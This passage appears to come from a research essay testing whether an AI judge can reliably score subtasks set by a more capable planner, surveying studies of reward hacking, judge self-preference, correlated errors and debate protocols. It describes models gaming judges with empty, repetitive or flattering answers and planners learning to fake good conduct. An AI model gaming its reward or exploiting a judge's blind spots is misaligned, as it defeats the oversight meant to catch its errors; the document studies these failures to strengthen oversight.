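Around step 270, however, the model began to exploit this reward as well, replying with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model gave these replies high scores because it scores each step without information about whether more text follows. Something similar happened in every run that used only the reward model's scores. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%.

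Training sometimes failed even when answers were checked. In another run, the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores, and the model started to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from repetitive answers helped little, because the model began to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

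Taking the minimum score also rewards a planner for using too few subtasks. If each score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest-scoring of five equally good parts will score about 1.2 points below its true value on average, and the lowest-scoring of ten about 1.5 points below. The planner can therefore gain by merging subtasks or by moving work into the unscored assembly. Averaging the scores instead would let the planner offset a bad part by adding several easy ones.

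### When the judge scores its own work

Mai and colleagues have the same model solve each subtask and score the solution. Current models tend to favour their own answers when they act as judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work, then each ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The difference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, when they ranked simulated conversations with patients.

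Comparing how different judges rank the same answer prevents a model from appearing biased just because it writes better answers. But the other seven judges are also AI models, so the study shows that a judge disagrees with them, not with doctors.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, which gave them correct answers to compare with. They calculated a ratio of false approvals:

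$$\frac{\Pr[\text{judge approves} \mid \text{its own output fails the criterion}]}{\Pr[\text{judge approves} \mid \text{an unrelated model's output fails it}]}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. When the criteria were tests of computer code, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. A judge can therefore be accurate overall while most of its mistakes favour itself. Most of the 12 judges favoured themselves on these tests, though usually by much less than GPT-5. When the criteria were simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two judges had a statistically clear preference for their own work. On medical conversations, where the reference was a majority vote of AI judges, five of the 12 were, if anything, harsher on their own work.

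Pombal and colleagues also found slightly more self-preference when judges assessed one criterion at a time than when they saw all the criteria together. They suggest that a narrow question may make it easier to excuse a failure. If so, this is a disadvantage of scoring parts separately.

Some apparent self-preference arises because a model that cannot solve a problem may approve a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this and found that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly where the judge was bad at the task, and longer reasoning reduced it. Pombal and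 colleagues found that more reasoning did not help on simple instructions.

What developers should do depends on why the judge favours its own work. If it favours the work because it is its own, they can have a different model score it. But if the judge lacks the knowledge to recognise the mistake, another model with the same gap will make the same error. In that case, the judge's scores would be most inflated on the subtasks it solves worst, so the planner would get more reward by posing more of them. The verifier could catch some of the wrong answers that the judge overrates, but not solutions that are correct but unacceptable.

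In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems and was trained on its own verdicts on the answers. In three of five runs, the share of answers it approved rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that were correct stayed near 24%. Approvals fell slightly in the other two. When a Qwen judge assessed the new answers from two of the three runs where approvals rose, its false approvals rose from 35% to over 60%, so a separate model gave little protection.

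The same study tested a judge that solved each problem before seeing the answer. This judge kept false approvals at about 0.5%, but the trained model's accuracy did not improve. Developers could try something similar with values by having the judge write down what a message may disclose before reading it. This would help only if the judge can correctly identify what people would object to.

*StraTA* (2026) reports a more favourable result. AI agents judged their own steps on simulated household and shopping tasks, and those judgements formed part of their reward. After GPT-5.5 audited 200 runs from each environment, the researchers concluded that the self-judgements were reliable in practice. But the self-judgements had only a small weight alongside a reward for completing the task. Mai and colleagues' framework has no comparable second source of reward for values.

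### Better judges and incomplete criteria

The rising scores and falling quality described so far can occur because the judge misapplies its criteria or because the criteria leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an experiment to separate these two causes. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own list of weighted criteria. A judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

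The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. Counting only new credits shows what the model is learning at that point and excludes mistakes that the judge was already making before training.

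| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15% to 21% throughout | 19% to 28% throughout |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the model's apparent progress was spurious. Training with the strong judge had a very different outcome, but an ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning of this. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with medical experts on other models' answers, the weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2 (F1 averaged over both verdicts).

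The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave full credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it treated something as stated when the answer had at most implied it. In the remaining 29%, it accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't meet the specific requirement. A judge of values could easily make the last mistake by giving a plan credit for protecting privacy just because the plan mentions privacy.

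In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the model trained with the strong judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but its factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and its conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80, as its answers became nearly three times as long.

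They attribute this to criteria that rewarded answers mainly for what they included. About 90% of the weight went to criteria such as listing three symptoms or advising the patient to see a doctor, and less than 9% to criteria that required the answer to be free of errors or other undesirable content. It is easy to list facts that an answer should contain, but very hard to list every way it could be misleading or padded. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria that it met fell slightly. The medical models in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which gained points for easy advice, seem to have had a similar problem.

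This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Mahmoud and colleagues never retrained the model with a different balance of criteria, and they ran each configuration only once. The panel consisted of AI models that may share blind spots with the training judges. Its instructions for judging overall quality also favoured the original model somewhat, because they told the panel to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer.

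The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench, the full benchmark that HealthBench-Hard is drawn from. Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts when it used the physicians' criteria and the original model on 57% when it judged overall quality. The average rating for overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 in the main test. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench's criteria put more weight on avoiding errors, but the panel did not see the criteria when it judged overall quality, so this weighting cannot explain the smaller drop in that rating. Training with the strong judge had some real benefits as well as harms, since GPT-4.1 also scored the trained model higher against the physicians' criteria, at 0.32 compared with 0.21 for the original.

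This result matters for Mai and colleagues because a judge could score every part correctly on the questions it was asked and still reward worse plans. For example, if the questions check only whether a message is polite and complete, no score falls when the planner adds a message that nobody needed.

### Predicting and detecting exploitation

A judge may have many weaknesses that a planner never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model already produces a kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. If one kind appears in 2% of the model's attempts and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it earns 1.2 rewards per 100 attempts. Another kind that appears in 0.5% of attempts and is accepted 90% of the time earns only 0.45. Training should reinforce the first kind sooner, even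 though the judge is worse at rejecting the second.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 kinds of empty answer to mathematics problems, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model being trained exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The weakness with the highest product came first in all 12, while the one the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

In a direct comparison of two judges, the model exploited the more accurate one more often. On hard problems, the judge with 97.9% accuracy failed in all three runs, and the one with 93.3% failed in one. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept a lone bracket as an answer, which hardly affected its accuracy because few ordinary answers look like that. The comparison is probably the clearest evidence that a judge's accuracy on ordinary work can be a poor guide to how well it will resist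 exploitation during training.

Exploitation also occurred only on problems that the model could rarely solve. The training method compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem, so when nearly all of them fail, an accepted trick has about 2.6 times as much influence as it would on an easy problem. Mai and colleagues want to train the planner on tasks too hard for people, where real successes may also be rare.

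These results come from one small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Empty answers were so rare in its natural output (19 in about 175,000) that Lyu and colleagues had to teach it to produce them before training began. Without this preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. A planner's evasions would probably be less obvious than a bracket, and developers would have to identify them before measuring how often they occur.

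Developers might instead look for exploitation during training. Wang and colleagues built training runs with a known bias by making the judge give a bonus for certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

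The model found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature often appeared in good answers. This is a problem for a judge of values, because the signals it is most likely to rely on are often the ones that usually accompany good conduct. A planner that mentions a guest's consent has usually obtained it, so training may reinforce the mention along with the real consent until the planner learns to mention consent without obtaining it.

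Wang and colleagues then gave an AI agent the training logs without telling it about the bias. By comparing early and late answers, the agent found the start of exploitation in all six runs, and its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that checked one step at a time missed three of the six. The comparison used only runs with exploitation, so it does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

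Mahmoud and colleagues' warning sign does not require another judge. They had the model write answers with the criteria in view and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without them. This likelihood rose while the model was really improving, and it peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. With the weak judge, the training score was still rising at that point, so it gave developers no reason to stop. But the measure shows only how well the model has learned the criteria, so it would not help if the criteria were incomplete.

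### Would stronger or newer judges solve the problem?

Mahmoud and colleagues' results are a good reason to use the strongest judge available. But their 120-billion-parameter judge supervised a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas Mai and colleagues need a human-level judge to supervise a planner more capable than itself. Replacing the judge with something as capable as the planner would bring back the original question of who supervises a system that capable. Cost also limits the use of stronger judges. Yang and colleagues used Sonnet only for occasional checks because it costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

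With the weak judge, the share of spurious new credits rose by about 25 percentage points whether the planner being trained had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Exploitation did not grow faster in the more capable planners, which is somewhat reassuring, but all three are far below the level of capability that motivates scalable oversight.

Mai and colleagues would retrain the judge regularly, which could correct weaknesses that the planner had learned to exploit. But the feedback would have to come quickly and cover the planner's latest subtasks as well as ordinary human-level tasks. Speed matters because exploitation in these studies often began within a few hundred steps and sometimes within 25.

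Correcting one weakness can also lead the model to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one kind of empty answer. In the two runs where the rule blocked the kind the model had exploited first, the model exploited another kind after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

Yang and colleagues kept changing the target by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. When they ignored half, the average score Sonnet gave the 8-billion-parameter model late in training was 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science than when they used all the criteria. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with all the criteria. Developers could similarly leave some subtasks unscored at random. Exploiting any single lenient subtask would then be less dependable, but it would still earn reward on average, so a patient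 planner could still learn to do it.

Using several judges has a similar limit. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different developers reduced self-preference without removing it.

A more promising option is to take part of the reward from a source the planner cannot influence, as *Stop Summation* did with checked answers. No rule can check values, but Mai and colleagues' subtasks are supposed to be simple enough for a person to assess. Developers could replace the judge's scores with human scores on a random tenth of the partial solutions. This would make it riskier for the planner to rely on faults that only the judge overlooks. It would not help with faults that people also overlook, such as a disclosure that seems harmless in each part and is objectionable only in the assembled plan.

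## How accurate the judge would have to be

If people scored a random tenth of the partial solutions, developers would learn how often the judge is wrong, but they would still have to decide what error rate is acceptable. The weak version of the assumption requires only that the judge "rarely" approves a part that people would reject. No experiment can refute that until "rarely" is given a number, and Mai and colleagues don't give one. Developers can derive it from the number of parts in a plan and the risk they will accept for the whole plan. Calculations below without a cited source are original and use made-up rates.

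### How small errors add up

Suppose a plan has $n$ parts, and let $e$ be the chance that a given part contains a violation and the judge approves it. If the parts are independent, the chance of at least one approved violation in the plan is

$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

| Chance per part ($e$) | Chance of at least one in 50 parts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.02% | 1% |

A judge that makes one mistake in a hundred parts would approve a violation in more than a third of 50-part plans. To keep this risk under 1%, it could make only about one mistake in 5,000 parts.

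Long tasks in which every step must be right have the same problem. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, overcame it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs that takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. A separate call to a language model chose each move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of any other. If a single call is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote is right with probability

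$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With calls that are 99% reliable and a lead of four votes, the chance of any mistake in a million moves is about 1%.

How much voting helps a judge depends on whether its misses are random. If the judge has a 30% chance of missing each violation on any vote, voting until one verdict leads by four cuts the miss rate to about 3%. If it always misses the same 30% of violations, the miss rate stays at 30% however many votes are taken.

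### Frequency and miss rate

The chance $e$ is the product of two rates:

$$e = q \times m,$$

where $q$ is the share of parts that contain a violation and $m$ is the share of those that the judge approves. The weak version of the assumption limits only $m$. If 2% of parts contain a violation and the judge misses 30% of them, $e$ is 0.6%, and about 26% of 50-part plans contain an approved violation. The table shows how accurate the judge must be to bring that down to 1%.

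| Parts with a violation ($q$) | Highest tolerable miss rate ($m$) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

A mediocre judge is therefore good enough for a planner that almost never produces violations. But training the planner on the judge's scores can raise both the violation rate and the judge's miss rate. If violations rose from 2% to 10% of parts and the miss rate from 30% to 60%, about 95% of plans would contain an approved violation. A 60% miss rate is plausible, since Mohammadi's step-checking judge missed seven of 13 naturally occurring faults.

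Developers could make the judge stricter, but wrong rejections add up in the same way. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of good parts, a veto will block 92% of flawless 50-part plans, so the planner will rarely be rewarded for good work.

A miss can also happen either because the judge misreads what it sees or because it never sees the relevant information. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies how a person can check a model's claims over several rounds, uses separate limits for how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Greater capability would reduce an AI judge's misreadings, but not the misses caused by information it never sees.

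### Are fifty parts fifty independent checks?

Errors may cluster, for example because the judge misunderstands the whole task. Suppose $e$ is still 1% on average, but the judge approves violations in all 50 parts of one plan in a hundred and makes no mistakes in the others. The share of plans with a violation falls from 39% to 1%, though the bad plans are far worse. If no plan contains more than one approved violation, the share rises to 50%. The share can never exceed $n \times e$, so an $e$ of 0.02% keeps it at or below 1% for 50-part plans, however the errors are correlated.

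Mai and colleagues' claim that the parts act as independent constraints is most plausible for harms that are visible in several parts. If the judge has an independent 30% chance of missing a harm in each part where it is visible, it will miss a harm visible in three parts only 2.7% of the time. But if the judge can never recognise a quarter of harms and misses the others about 7% of the time on each check, its average miss rate is still about 30%, yet it will miss about 25% of harms on all three checks. A harm visible in only one part gets only one check, however many parts the plan has.

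Whether the checks are independent therefore depends on whether the judge repeats its mistakes. Most of the evidence compares different models, which should have less in common than repeated checks by a single judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

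*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy, so a separate judge would not fully remove self-preference.

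Later studies estimated how many independent opinions a panel of judges provides. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason first slightly increased the correlation. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But even on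 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) has the most relevant results for values. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of responses from a dataset of safety preferences. The judges were right 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so the three together provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. On a general benchmark, where they were over 90% accurate, the correlation was almost as high, at 0.56. Adding weaker open models provided more independent evidence, but the majority vote of the best mixed panel was still right only 71% of the time on the safety data.

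*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had a similar result with 15 models. Their majority vote was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, although on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

These studies gave several models the same question, whereas Mai and colleagues give one judge many different parts, so the studies don't show how often one judge overlooks the same harm in different subtasks. But if models from rival companies share this many errors, one model's verdicts on the same kind of harm probably aren't independent. The claim about independent constraints seems wrong for harms that the judge doesn't recognise, which are the harms a planner is most likely to learn to exploit.

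An average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. Bowkis and colleagues point out that research results can be dependent as a group even if no two of them are correlated. They conclude that existing methods for splitting tasks can't properly recombine uncertain, correlated judgements.

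### When a plan can survive single errors

So far, one approved violation has been enough to spoil a plan. That is reasonable for disclosing a diagnosis, which nobody can undo, but too strict for one curt sentence in 50 messages. If serious harm instead takes three approved violations, and each part has an independent 1% chance of containing one, the probability of three or more in 50 parts is 1.4%, compared with 39% for at least one. Clustered errors could remove much of this benefit by raising the probability of three or more to as much as 17% at the same average error rate.

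Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, make an argument of this kind for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline data centre, and developers keep retraining it as it works. Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, and argue that a system with a low enough error rate can't take that many before developers reset it. They expect random errors by the human judges to cancel out during training, but not systematic ones, and leave open how low the systematic error must be. They say the argument fails where a few errors can cause great harm, and they exclude questions that involve value judgements, so it offers little direct support for an AI judge of values.

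The rule for combining the parts also matters. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), one AI, Alice, supports a claim by splitting it into smaller claims, and another, Bob, looks for a false one. Suppose the main claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the main claim is false, she must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a misrepresented paper by picking at random from those she cites in support. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, misrepresenting a single paper could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Li and colleagues let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to single errors.

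In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) rely on the same property to verify a single AI's work. If the result stays the same when a small share of the human answers are wrong, people can spot-check the answers instead of checking them all. To make a task robust in this way, they suggest rewording questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

A veto isn't robust in this way, because one wrong approval can let through a plan that should fail. The good parts of a plan also shouldn't be able to offset a disclosure that ruins someone's privacy.

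When scores are added, the main danger is persistent bias. If the judge is biased by up to $b$ points on each part, it can misjudge the difference between two plans with $n$ parts each by up to $2nb$. With 50 parts and a bias of up to 0.1 points, the better plan is certain to get the higher total only if it is more than 10 points better. So the strong version can also tolerate some error, but how much depends on how far apart competing plans usually are.

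### Errors in unknown places

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Geoffrey Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, left open whether debate could work if the human judgements it relied on were sometimes wrong. In May 2025, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, of UK AISI, proposed addressing this by assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones.

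Their protocol requires Alice's argument to withstand this uncertainty. Bob, who is trying to refute her, chooses a rule that picks out no more than the assumed fraction of questions, and he can replace the human answers to those questions with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. Hilton and Irving are less sure what happens with realistic debaters.

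The fraction of questions that people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. Hilton and Irving distinguish the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters end up asking. Debaters may learn to ask strange questions that people almost never meet, and people could get most of these wrong. A low error rate on normal questions therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

Suppose an AI judge is wrong about every booking message that mentions a guest's illness and right about everything else, and these messages make up 0.02% of ordinary subtasks. If a tenth of a trained planner's subtasks are messages of this kind, the judge will be wrong on 10% of them, 500 times as often. If training makes no kind of subtask more than $c$ times as common, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of $c$. Developers can inspect the planner's subtasks to estimate how much more common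 each kind has become, but a narrow kind could have grown much more than the broad category that contains it.

A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure the fraction, since many of the questions have no known true answers to compare with people's verdicts. A reply suggested two methods. For some questions, more people with more expertise and time can produce better answers, and comparing these with ordinary verdicts gives a partial estimate. Otherwise, developers can raise the fraction of errors that the protocol must withstand until the protocol starts to prevent useful work, then lower that fraction slightly.

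Comparison with experts won't reveal mistakes that the experts share. Developers can raise the fraction as far as is practical, but they still won't know whether the real error rate is below the level it protects against. The objection therefore seems largely right. It is less serious if the reference standard is defined as the considered verdict of a stated group, because developers can then measure disagreement with that group, though they still wouldn't know whether the group was right.

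Another comment pointed out that the human answers relevant to a particular dispute may be a tiny share of all answers, so Bob could reject every one of them. If verdicts on whether to tell restaurants about illnesses make up less than the permitted fraction, Alice may be unable to defend even a good booking message. A protocol that tolerates errors on any question may therefore be unable to settle narrow ones.

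### How many verdicts developers would have to check

Suppose developers check $N$ randomly chosen verdicts and find no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^N$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/N$. They can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

$$\frac{3}{N}.$$

To show that $e$ is below 0.02%, developers would have to check about 15,000 partial solutions and find no approved violations. If they found one, they would need about 24,000 checks in total. At two minutes each, 15,000 checks take 500 hours. Developers could do that once, but the result would apply only to the subtasks the planner was producing at the time, so they would have to repeat the check as training changed those subtasks.

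The sample also has to be larger if errors cluster. For judges that mark responses against a checklist, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately for each item, with margins of error that allow for clustering within a question. If the 15,000 verdicts came in groups of ten, each group from a single task, and errors within a group had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide only as much information as about 5,400 independent verdicts.

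Testing the miss rate directly takes far fewer cases. To show that the judge misses less than 1% of violations, developers need it to catch every one of about 300 known violations. Doing this separately for ten kinds of subtask takes about 3,000 violations. But violations that developers write themselves may be easier to catch than the planner's, and developers would still need to estimate how often the planner produces violations.

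The human labels may be a bigger obstacle than the number of cases. The trained experts who labelled agents' steps for AgentProcessBench initially disagreed on 10.9% of them, more than 500 times the 0.02% that developers would be trying to detect. With labels like these, most of the judge's apparent errors could be cases where the right verdict is disputed, and people would have to settle each one before counting it.

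## Tests that could refute the assumption

Checking the judge's verdicts can count against the assumption only if developers say in advance what it has to achieve. Mai and colleagues say only that the judge's verdicts will be "value-consistent", which is compatible with almost any result.

### A statement that can fail

An experiment could refute this version of the weak assumption, whose details are invented:

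> A planner arranges group events. The judge sees each subtask, its partial solution and a list of the personal details disclosed so far. In every kind of subtask (messages, searches, bookings and payments), the judge approves at most 2% of the partial solutions that a panel of five trained raters would reject, and rejects at most 5% of those the panel would accept. Both limits still hold after 500 steps of training the planner on the judge's scores.

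The statement specifies the kind of task, the reference standard, the context the judge sees, the tolerance and the amount of training. If developers left any of these open, they could explain away a bad result by saying, for example, that the raters were the wrong people or that the judge should have seen more of the plan. The amount of training matters because the planner learns from the judge's scores.

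For the strong version, developers would instead set a limit on the bias in the scores. They might require the judge's and the panel's average scores to differ by at most 0.1 points in every kind of subtask, once both use the same unit.

### Who decides what is simple enough?

Mai and colleagues want the planner to "create subtasks simple enough for an aligned human-level AI to solve and judge". A defender of the assumption can then answer every failure by saying that the subtask wasn't simple enough. If "simple enough" just means that the judge gets it right, no result can count against the judge.

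Developers have to decide which subtasks are simple enough without looking at the judge's verdicts. Otherwise, they could dismiss any error by saying the subtask wasn't simple enough. For example, they could count a subtask as simple enough if at least four of five raters give the same verdict after working alone for ten minutes. If the judge gets such a subtask wrong, the error counts as evidence against the assumption.

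Developers also have to report how many subtasks fail the criterion. If each subtask independently has a 90% chance of passing, all the subtasks pass in only about 35% of ten-part tasks. The judge could then be accurate on every simple subtask while the framework failed on most tasks. That failure would count against a separate premise, that the planner can divide tasks adequately.

### Eight tests

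Each test compares the judge with people, because people's verdicts also change with order and context. The tests of different divisions and of repeated trade-offs apply to the strong version, since they use scores. Comparing parts with wholes tests part-whole agreement, which neither version requires.

| Test | Predicted result | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the judge with better-informed experts | False approvals stay within the tolerance in every kind of subtask | False approvals exceed it in at least one kind |
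| Divide one solution in several ways | The judge's total changes only as much as people's total | One division raises the judge's total but not people's |
| Put one trade-off into several subtasks | The judge's exchange rate between two values changes only if people's does | The judge's rate changes and people's doesn't |
| Add context step by step | The judge reverses a verdict when people do | Irrelevant details reverse verdicts, or relevant ones don't |
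| Compare parts with wholes | All the parts pass if and only if the whole is acceptable | All the parts pass in a plan that people reject, or a part fails in one they accept |
| Plant violations beside clean copies | The judge rejects the violation and accepts the clean copy | It misses more violations than the tolerance allows |
| Train a planner on the judge's scores | False approvals stay within the tolerance throughout | False approvals rise above it during training |
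| Update the judge | Verdicts change wherever the changed value is at stake, and nowhere else | They change in some kinds of subtask only, or in unrelated ones |

### Experts with more time and information

In the first test, experts have several hours to review a sample of the planner's partial solutions and can look up anything they need, such as whether a guest agreed to a disclosure. If the judge approves many parts that these experts reject, it may have the wrong values or may only have lacked their information. Comparing the judge with a second group of experts, who see exactly what it sees, can show which explanation is right.

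The second group also shows how much people disagree with one another. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of baseline in a statistical test. At least three people label each item. The test repeatedly replaces one randomly chosen person's label with the AI's and measures whether the panel agrees less. By default, the AI passes if the test shows with 95% confidence that disagreement rises by less than 10%. Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt, and 95 passed when each judge used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

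In this invented example, the well-informed panel accepts 1,000 partial solutions and rejects 200. The rejected ones are 100 booking steps and 100 messages to guests. The judge and one expert from the second group then assess all 1,200.

| | Expert with the judge's information | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Good parts rejected | 50 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
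| Bad booking steps approved | 8 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Bad messages approved | 8 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

The judge is slightly better than the expert by both overall measures, and it might well pass a test of overall agreement such as Omar and colleagues'. But suppose the developers decided beforehand that, in each kind of subtask, the share of violations the judge misses may be at most 2 percentage points higher than the expert's. In booking steps it is 22 points higher, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the assumption fails for this judge. A lack of information can't be the main reason, because the expert had the same information and caught 92% of these violations.

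The result for messages is inconclusive. The judge's miss rate was 2 percentage points lower than the expert's, but the margin of error is about 7 points, so the judge's true miss rate could be 5 points higher than the expert's.

A judge that matched the expert still wouldn't be good enough for the framework, because its 8% miss rate would exceed the 2% limit in the statement above. Developers therefore need a fixed limit as well as a human baseline.

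These tests also need enough violations, which a random sample may not contain. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but kappa was only 0.14 because the step was nearly always present. We can learn little from such labels about whether anyone would notice a missing step.

### Different divisions of one solution

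Testers can cut the same finished plan into five, ten or twenty parts without changing its text, and have the judge score each version. A judge that gives a higher total to one version would reward the planner for dividing tasks that way.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, did something similar with marking criteria. Some of the physicians' criteria in a medical benchmark bundle several requirements and ask for "all of" them or "at least one of" them. Dixit and Hosseini split each bundle into separate criteria that shared its points equally, and the same AI grader marked the same answers again. On the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" bundles lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, while splitting the "all of" bundles raised them by 19. They had predicted the direction of both changes. Greater leniency alone can't explain the result, because it would have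 raised both scores.

The grader may have made no mistakes. An answer that meets one of three listed requirements earns full marks under an "at least one" bundle, but only a third of the marks when the bundle is split into three criteria. A change in the judge's total therefore refutes the assumption only if people's total stays the same. The ranking of the six AI models in the study stayed the same, but all six faced the same criteria, whereas a planner chooses its own division.

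Researchers had seen the problem earlier in FActScore, a metric that splits a text into claims and checks each one against a trusted source. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) found that the score depended on how the text was split, so the metric could count errors made in splitting the text as errors by the AI that wrote it.

The judge's workload is another possible explanation. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 marked an attempt to replicate a research paper against 116 criteria. Its kappa with expert graders was 0.60 when it returned every verdict at once and 0.79 when it worked through the criteria in smaller groups, even with the same total computing budget. Testers should therefore have the judge return the same number of verdicts at a time for every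 division.

### The same trade-off in different subtasks

Suppose disclosing a guest's allergy saves the guest some time on the phone. Testers can vary the time saved until the judge is indifferent between a version with the disclosure and one without it, and repeat this in several kinds of subtask. If the judge requires a saving of 10 minutes in a message and 25 in a booking, while people require 10 in both, the judge has no common scale across subtasks. The strong version of the assumption would then be false for this judge, even if the judge got every clear case right.

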